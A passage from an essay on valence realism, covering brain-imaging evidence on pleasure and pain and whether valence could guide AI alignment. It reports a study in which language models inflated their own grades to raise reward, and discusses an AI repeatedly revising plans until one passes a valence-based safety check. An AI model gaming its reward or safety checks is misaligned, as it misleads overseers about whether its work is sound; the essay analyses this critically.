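Another critic in the 2019 discussion argued that valence has no definition apart from behaviour. For any formal description of negative valence, the critic argued, an engineer could build an agent that maximises whatever fits the description but behaves exactly like a human pursuing happiness. The critic concluded that what counts as positive or negative depends on the agent's environment.

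Johnson accepted that someone could build such an agent but predicted that it would be very inefficient, because it would have to maximise dissonance internally while seeking out harmonious patterns in the world. On his view, feeling good and seeking go together because minds built that way are more efficient, which would explain why evolution produced creatures that mostly enjoy what they pursue. However, he has not shown that the inefficiency exists.

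The thought experiment doesn't refute valence realism, because a realist can say that the agent is possible but miserable. A functionalist would say that the agent is happy and that the formal description was wrong. Ordinary choices can't show which of them is right, because people with addictions already pursue things they barely enjoy. Those people can say that they barely enjoy them, whereas this agent would insist that it felt wonderful. The realist must therefore accept that an agent's choices and sincere reports could all be misleading about its valence, which makes it considerably harder to calibrate an instrument.

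### Do pleasures have anything in common?

Philosophers have an older reason to doubt that valence is one thing, called the heterogeneity problem. Finishing a crossword, eating chocolate, and hearing that a friend has recovered from an illness are all pleasant, but it is hard to find a feeling they share. Some philosophers conclude that pleasures are united by the person's attitude toward them, such as wanting the experience to continue for its own sake. Byrnes describes pleasure in a similar way.

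Others compare pleasantness to loudness. A violin and a jackhammer sound nothing alike, but a listener can tell which is louder. Pleasantness could likewise be a dimension along which experiences vary, rather than a separate ingredient in them. This view is coherent, and it gives valence realists the answer they need. But introspection alone can't show that pleasantness works like loudness, since people can also rank restaurants from best to worst without all good restaurants sharing one quality.

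Brain imaging can partly test whether valence is one thing in human brains. If it is, a pattern of activity that tracks it in one setting should also track it in others. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect* (2022), Čeko, Kragel and Woo used fMRI to scan 55 people while exposing them to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant pictures and unpleasant sounds. They found patterns specific to each, but also one that tracked unpleasantness across all four, which suggests that different kinds of unpleasantness share something in the brain.

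It is less clear that pleasure and displeasure are opposite ends of one scale. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, gave 58 people chocolate fluid and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and asked them to rate their feelings continuously. A single model predicted ratings of both pleasure and pain, but only weakly. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.11 in this group and 0.10 in a separate group of 62 people, so they accounted for about 1% of the variation. A model of the feelings' intensity, regardless of whether they were good or bad, did better, at 0.25 and 0.16.

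A model trained on pleasure and pain together might succeed by learning two separate codes and combining them. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, used a stricter test. They analysed scans of three people who each spent about 18 hours in the scanner smelling and rating 160 odours. They trained a model only on the pleasant smells and tested whether it could predict how unpleasant the others were, then did the reverse. If the brain uses one scale from foul to lovely, the model should rank the smells it wasn't trained on in the right order.

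It did not do so in any region they examined. In the amygdala and the piriform cortex, which processes smell, the predictions were no better than chance, which suggests separate codes for pleasant and unpleasant smells. In the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, the predictions were slightly but reliably backwards, so the model tended to score the foulest smells as the nicest. This would happen if the region represented how strongly a smell affects someone, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. When Sagar and colleagues trained a model on all the smells together, it predicted pleasantness in every region, so the usual method can suggest a single scale where the stricter test finds none.

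Ke, Song and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with films in *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*. They used scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock* and 35 watching *Friday Night Lights*, with ratings from 120 other viewers. A model of arousal, or how worked up viewers felt, built from one programme also predicted arousal in the other and in two further sets of scans. They found no model of valence that generalised in this way. Inconsistent ratings are unlikely to be the reason, since viewers of the same episode largely agreed about when it felt good or bad.

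Together these studies suggest that the strength of a feeling is easier to detect in brain scans than its direction. This is evidence against a single scale of valence in the human brain, but only mild evidence, because three people is a very small sample and each point in an fMRI image averages over many neurons, which could hide a common code. Models like these could also miss the property Johnson is looking for, which belongs to the whole pattern of activity. If pleasure and displeasure turned out to be two things, valence realism would need revising, though perhaps not abandoning, since STV already seems to need one quantity for pleasure and another for pain.

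If better scanners found one pattern that tracked valence in every person and setting, that would be good evidence for a common human mechanism, but it would not establish a law for all minds. Similarly, a biologist who studied only mammals might wrongly conclude that all blood carries oxygen with iron-based haemoglobin, when octopuses use a copper-based protein. The two kinds of blood share the function of carrying oxygen, which is the sort of unity a functionalist expects. Shlegeris made much the same point about symmetry. Even if it explained valence in humans, he would be extremely surprised if every conscious system that learns and pursues goals had to work that way.

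Finding the same pattern in an octopus would be stronger evidence, since its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. But if Byrnes is right about the worm-like ancestors, humans and octopuses may have inherited related signals from them, which could explain even that match.

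## Could valence serve as a target for aligning AI?

Aligning an AI means making it act on an appropriate set of values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad split this into the normative problem of choosing the values and the technical problem of making an AI act on them. Johnson hoped that a science of valence would help with both.

Human preferences are difficult to use as an alignment target because they can be inconsistent. Someone might prefer the beach to the city, the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the beach. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because the beach would have to score higher than itself. An AI that maximises a score can't adopt them until someone makes them consistent, and different ways of doing so give different goals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which reviews 94 papers in the field, reports that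 researchers often work on "value alignment" without specifying what they mean by human values.

In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson calls this the "Value Problem". In a passage quoted in QRI's wiki, he says the best approach at the time was to build systems that learn what people value by watching them. Such a system may overfit, matching the behaviour it has seen but going wrong in new situations. Human values are also fuzzy and inconsistent, which more data wouldn't fix. Johnson considered research on valence "centrally necessary" for a good answer, though he didn't think it could solve AI safety by itself.

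### Ten reasons from 2015

A year before the book, Johnson published a blog post listing ten ways research on valence might make AI safer. Most fall under three uses.

The most ambitious proposal is to make valence the AI's goal. If pleasure is a core part of what people value, or should value, engineers could use an exact definition of it to decide what to maximise and how to specify it. Johnson also hoped to build makeshift goals for emulated brains and brain-like AIs, and to bring an AI's official goal into line with its happiness. He thinks the two can differ because a goal is an abstraction, while happiness probably depends on how a system is built. Research on valence might also clarify wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward instead of doing its job.

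A more modest use of valence is to check plans that an AI makes for other goals. People would ask the AI how a plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to pleasure. If the plan would greatly reduce that pattern, it is probably bad, even if pleasure isn't what ultimately matters.

Understanding valence could also help people detect suffering in AI systems. Johnson expected many early systems to work badly, and wanted researchers to be able to halt any that were suffering profoundly. A definition of suffering would make it easier to forbid an AI from simulating people in so much detail that the simulated people suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime".

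The remaining points are broader benefits, such as less philosophical confusion, drugs that make thinking more pleasant, and a happier society with more reason to care about its survival. Johnson warned that the same knowledge could lead to mass emotional manipulation and totalitarianism.

### Consciousness against pure replicators

In an interview with Adam Ford, Gómez Emilsson argued that proxies for wellbeing, such as self-report, become unreliable when something optimises for them. A company that paid managers for high scores on a staff happiness survey would probably get high scores, whether or not its staff were happier. He thinks a science of valence would supply the quantity these proxies stand in for.

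Proxies do fail this way in AI training. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested two small language models on three tasks. When the grades a model gave itself determined its reward, the model inflated those grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising.

But a score from a brain scan is also a proxy. In the earlier invented example of three resonances, doubling the power of each would double QRI's consonance score, whether or not the person felt better. Even if valence is real, an AI rewarded for that score would be optimising a measurement of valence, and could learn to strengthen brain activity rather than improve anyone's life.

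Gómez Emilsson also worries about what happens over a much longer period. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) he introduced the "pure replicator", an intelligence that doesn't care about the valence of its own experiences or anyone else's and puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing. He formalised the idea in *The Universal Plot* (2017). Suppose an intelligence is choosing a system, such as a brain or a computer, to do some work. The system will receive various inputs *i*, each with probability *P*(*i*). Its expected value to the intelligence is

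Σ *P*(*i*) × *U*(efficiency on *i*, valence on *i*),

where *U* is how much the intelligence values a given combination of efficiency and valence. For an altruist, *U* rises with valence. For a pure replicator, valence makes no difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miserable system has efficiency 10 and valence −5, while a happy one has efficiency 9 and valence +5. An altruist who adds the two numbers prefers the happy system, by 14 to 5, while a replicator that counts only efficiency prefers the miserable one, by 10 to 9. If each adopts the system it prefers and copies itself in proportion to its efficiency, the replicator gains on the altruist by a factor of 10/9 in every round. After 44 rounds, its copies outnumber the altruist's by about a hundred to one.

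The conclusion depends on altruism being a net disadvantage. Gómez Emilsson considers environments that reward altruism, but expects entities from harsher and more efficient environments to overrun most of them. He also considers a singleton, a single power that controls the world and could prevent the competition. The outcome also depends heavily on whether feelings help minds compute. Even pure replicators would fill the world with bliss if only pleasant states helped, but they would make it hell if only unpleasant ones did. He thinks it more likely that each is useful in some contexts.

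This is a reasonable worry, but it gives little support to valence realism. Anyone who cares about suffering can fear a future run by intelligences that don't, even if they think "suffering" is a loose term. Valence realism would add that there is a fact about which systems are suffering, and no one can fill in the numbers in Gómez Emilsson's formula without such a fact.

### What the proposal needs

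For valence to work as an AI's goal, four things must be true:

1. Valence is real.
2. Someone can measure it in any system.
3. It is what ought to be promoted.
4. Engineers can make an AI pursue it.

Valence realism implies that valence can be measured in principle, but it doesn't provide an instrument for measuring it. Johnson himself gave QRI's score only slightly better than even odds of tracking valence, and his estimate applied only to humans.

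Qualia Computing's *Thoughts on the 'Is-Ought Problem' from a Qualia Realist Point of View* argues that valence ought to be promoted. On this view, intense feelings have an intrinsic "ought" quality, which is easiest to see in extremes such as the bliss of MDMA or the pain of kidney stones. This is partly persuasive, since a person with a kidney stone wants the pain to stop whether or not they hold an ethical theory. But the argument needs a further step to show that anyone should relieve a stranger's pain, and another to show that nothing besides valence matters. Many parents would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe their missing child was safe, even if it made them feel much better.

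*Researching valence for AI alignment* proposes that valence could provide "computer-legible targets" and raises the possibility that an AI that independently discovered valence realism might offer a "get out clause" for alignment. The usual objection to relying on such a discovery is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes: with some caveats, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he imagines an AI that masters molecular nanotechnology and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. He appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from facts alone. Similarly, a skilled torturer may understand pain very well and use that understanding to cause more of it.

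A defender could answer that the torturer doesn't feel the victim's pain, and that an AI which felt it would care. But this requires an AI that can feel. In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (2022), Gómez Emilsson argues that digital computers will remain unconscious until they use physical fields in a particular way. He also told Ford that he doubted a non-conscious AI could explore all kinds of experience. If he is right, a digital AI could learn every equation about pain without feeling the pain that is supposed to motivate it. QRI's view of computers therefore makes it less likely that a digital AI would become benevolent by discovering valence realism.

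### What would an AI that maximised symmetry create?

Taylor thinks that even if all four conditions held and STV were correct, the resulting goal would plainly be a bad thing to optimise. She values interestingness, which seems closer to complexity than to simplicity, whereas an optimiser of symmetry would favour simple, repetitive states. Johnson noticed a related problem in *Principia Qualia*. If STV is combined with IIT, maximising symmetry makes Φ, the supposed amount of consciousness, drop very rapidly, because a fully symmetrical system lacks the complexity that Φ requires. The AI might therefore create perfectly harmonious states that contain almost no consciousness.

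Johnson's partial answer is that a state's moral importance depends on its consciousness and intensity as well as its valence. Suppose, for illustration, that symmetry *s* runs from 0 to 1, that Φ = 1 − *s*, and that a state's value is the product *s*Φ. The best state is then at *s* = 1/2 rather than at perfect symmetry. If Φ instead falls as (1 − *s*)², the best state is at *s* = 1/3. The AI's target would therefore depend on how Φ varies with symmetry, which nobody has measured, and on someone's choice of rule for combining the quantities.

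This answer also doesn't address Taylor's concern about interestingness, because the AI might find the best state and copy it forever. Johnson suggests that humans avoid something similar through boredom, which he calls an "anti-wireheading" technology that stops people from getting stuck in simple pleasures. An AI that maximised pleasure would have an obvious reason to remove boredom.

Taylor's other objection, about pain, is that if people write down exactly what they value most, they also show an enemy how to minimise it, which the enemy could use as a threat. Under STV, a formula for pleasure alone wouldn't show how to cause agony, because pain needs a separate quantity. But an AI meant to prevent agony would need the formula for pain that Johnson chose to withhold.

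Taylor had described Johnson as wanting to optimise the universe for pleasure. Johnson replied that *Principia Qualia* makes no such claim. He said that since writing it he had moved away from hedonic utilitarianism as a practical ethics. Hedonic utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Johnson now considers himself "a solid believer in virtue ethics", which judges actions by the character they express, and says his aim in this research is knowledge.

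This is a fair defence of the book, which calls for research on valence rather than for maximising it. The 2015 post did suggest maximising valence, but only if pleasure proved central to human values. Johnson's later position also removes the proposal's reason to maximise valence, because a virtuous agent would care about honesty and fairness as well as suffering, and would need some way to weigh them against each other.

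Valence might still help people understand their own values. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* takes this approach and credits QRI with promoting it, but bases valence on predictive coding (the theory that brains constantly predict their inputs and signal their errors) rather than symmetry. Some alignment researchers agree that human values are confusing but doubt that anyone has to define them before building a safe AI, and if so, alignment can proceed without a theory of valence.

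### Valence as a check

Johnson's proposal to check an AI's plans requires much less. A large fall in pleasure only has to be a fairly reliable sign that something has gone wrong, as a fever is to a doctor. Nobody has to believe that pleasure is all that matters or train an AI to pursue it.

The check would catch only some bad plans. It might stop a plan that made everyone miserable, but a plan to drug everyone into contentment would pass. It would also raise false alarms, for example about telling patients bad news they need to hear. Johnson's wording allows for false alarms, since he says only that a plan is "probably" bad if it greatly reduces pleasure.

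There are two larger difficulties. In Johnson's version, people ask the AI to predict the effects of its own plan, so the check is only as good as the AI's honesty and foresight. And if the AI can keep revising its plans until one passes, it can optimize for passing the check. If each harmful plan has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A check on valence would therefore work best alongside other checks, with a separate system making the predictions and a strict limit on attempts.

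With those precautions, this use withstands most of the objections to valence as a goal. But for plans that affect only people, it hardly depends on valence realism, because it requires only a measure that works in human brains. Byrnes could therefore accept it without changing his mind about pleasure. Such a measure is still some way off, since brain scans have so far predicted people's ratings only weakly. Valence realism would matter more for plans that affect animals or artificial minds, where nobody knows how to check an instrument's readings.

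### Looking for suffering in machines

The third use is detecting suffering in AI, but if QRI is right that digital computers are unconscious, even a perfect detector would find none in today's systems. In *Costs of Embodiment*, Gómez Emilsson argues that digital computation doesn't seem able to bind many pieces of information into a single experience, and that a machine can reproduce a brain's inputs and outputs without reproducing what happens inside. Johnson (2024), in *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness*, argues that a theory of consciousness should start from atoms rather than bits, and that brains and computers differ greatly in the relevant physical structure. He adds that computational efficiency considerations may reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

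If QRI is right that ordinary AI software is not conscious, the software cannot suffer and people can devote their concern to humans and animals, but if QRI is wrong, a detector built on its theory could miss an enormous amount of suffering. QRI's arguments that machines are unconscious are separate from its case for valence realism, so someone could accept that valence is real and still worry that chatbots suffer.

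The philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) suggests a way to act without settling whether an AI is conscious. Researchers would ask whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. This is useful if they can identify those states. Reward may not identify them, because, as *The talker feeler gap* points out, training an AI to maximise "reward" gives no reason to expect that success feels pleasant. In a conscious AI, reward and pleasure could rise together, move in opposite directions or be unrelated. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's discovery of 171 "emotion vectors", emotion-like patterns inside a model that affect how it behaves, but the finding doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

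QRI has continued to work on artificial consciousness. Gómez Emilsson and three co-authors wrote an essay on how to conceive of a conscious AI, for which they shared the Institute of Noetic Sciences' $100,000 *Linda G. O'Bryant Noetic Sciences Research Prize* with two other groups in 2025. In November 2025 QRI sought $1.5 million for its 2026 programme, which it described as consciousness research and the reduction of suffering.

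*The 2026 Program* describes how a separate group, the Center for Sentience, intends to study symmetry in AI models directly. The group plans to use STV to find structures in neural computation that go with positive valence. It aims to draft a mathematical definition by the end of 2026 and test it later, and it doesn't claim that current AI systems are conscious. But if Johnson is right to start from atoms rather than bits, symmetry in a model's computations could be the wrong thing to measure. The same computations can run on chips with different physical layouts, and on his view those chips might not have the same feelings, if they have any.
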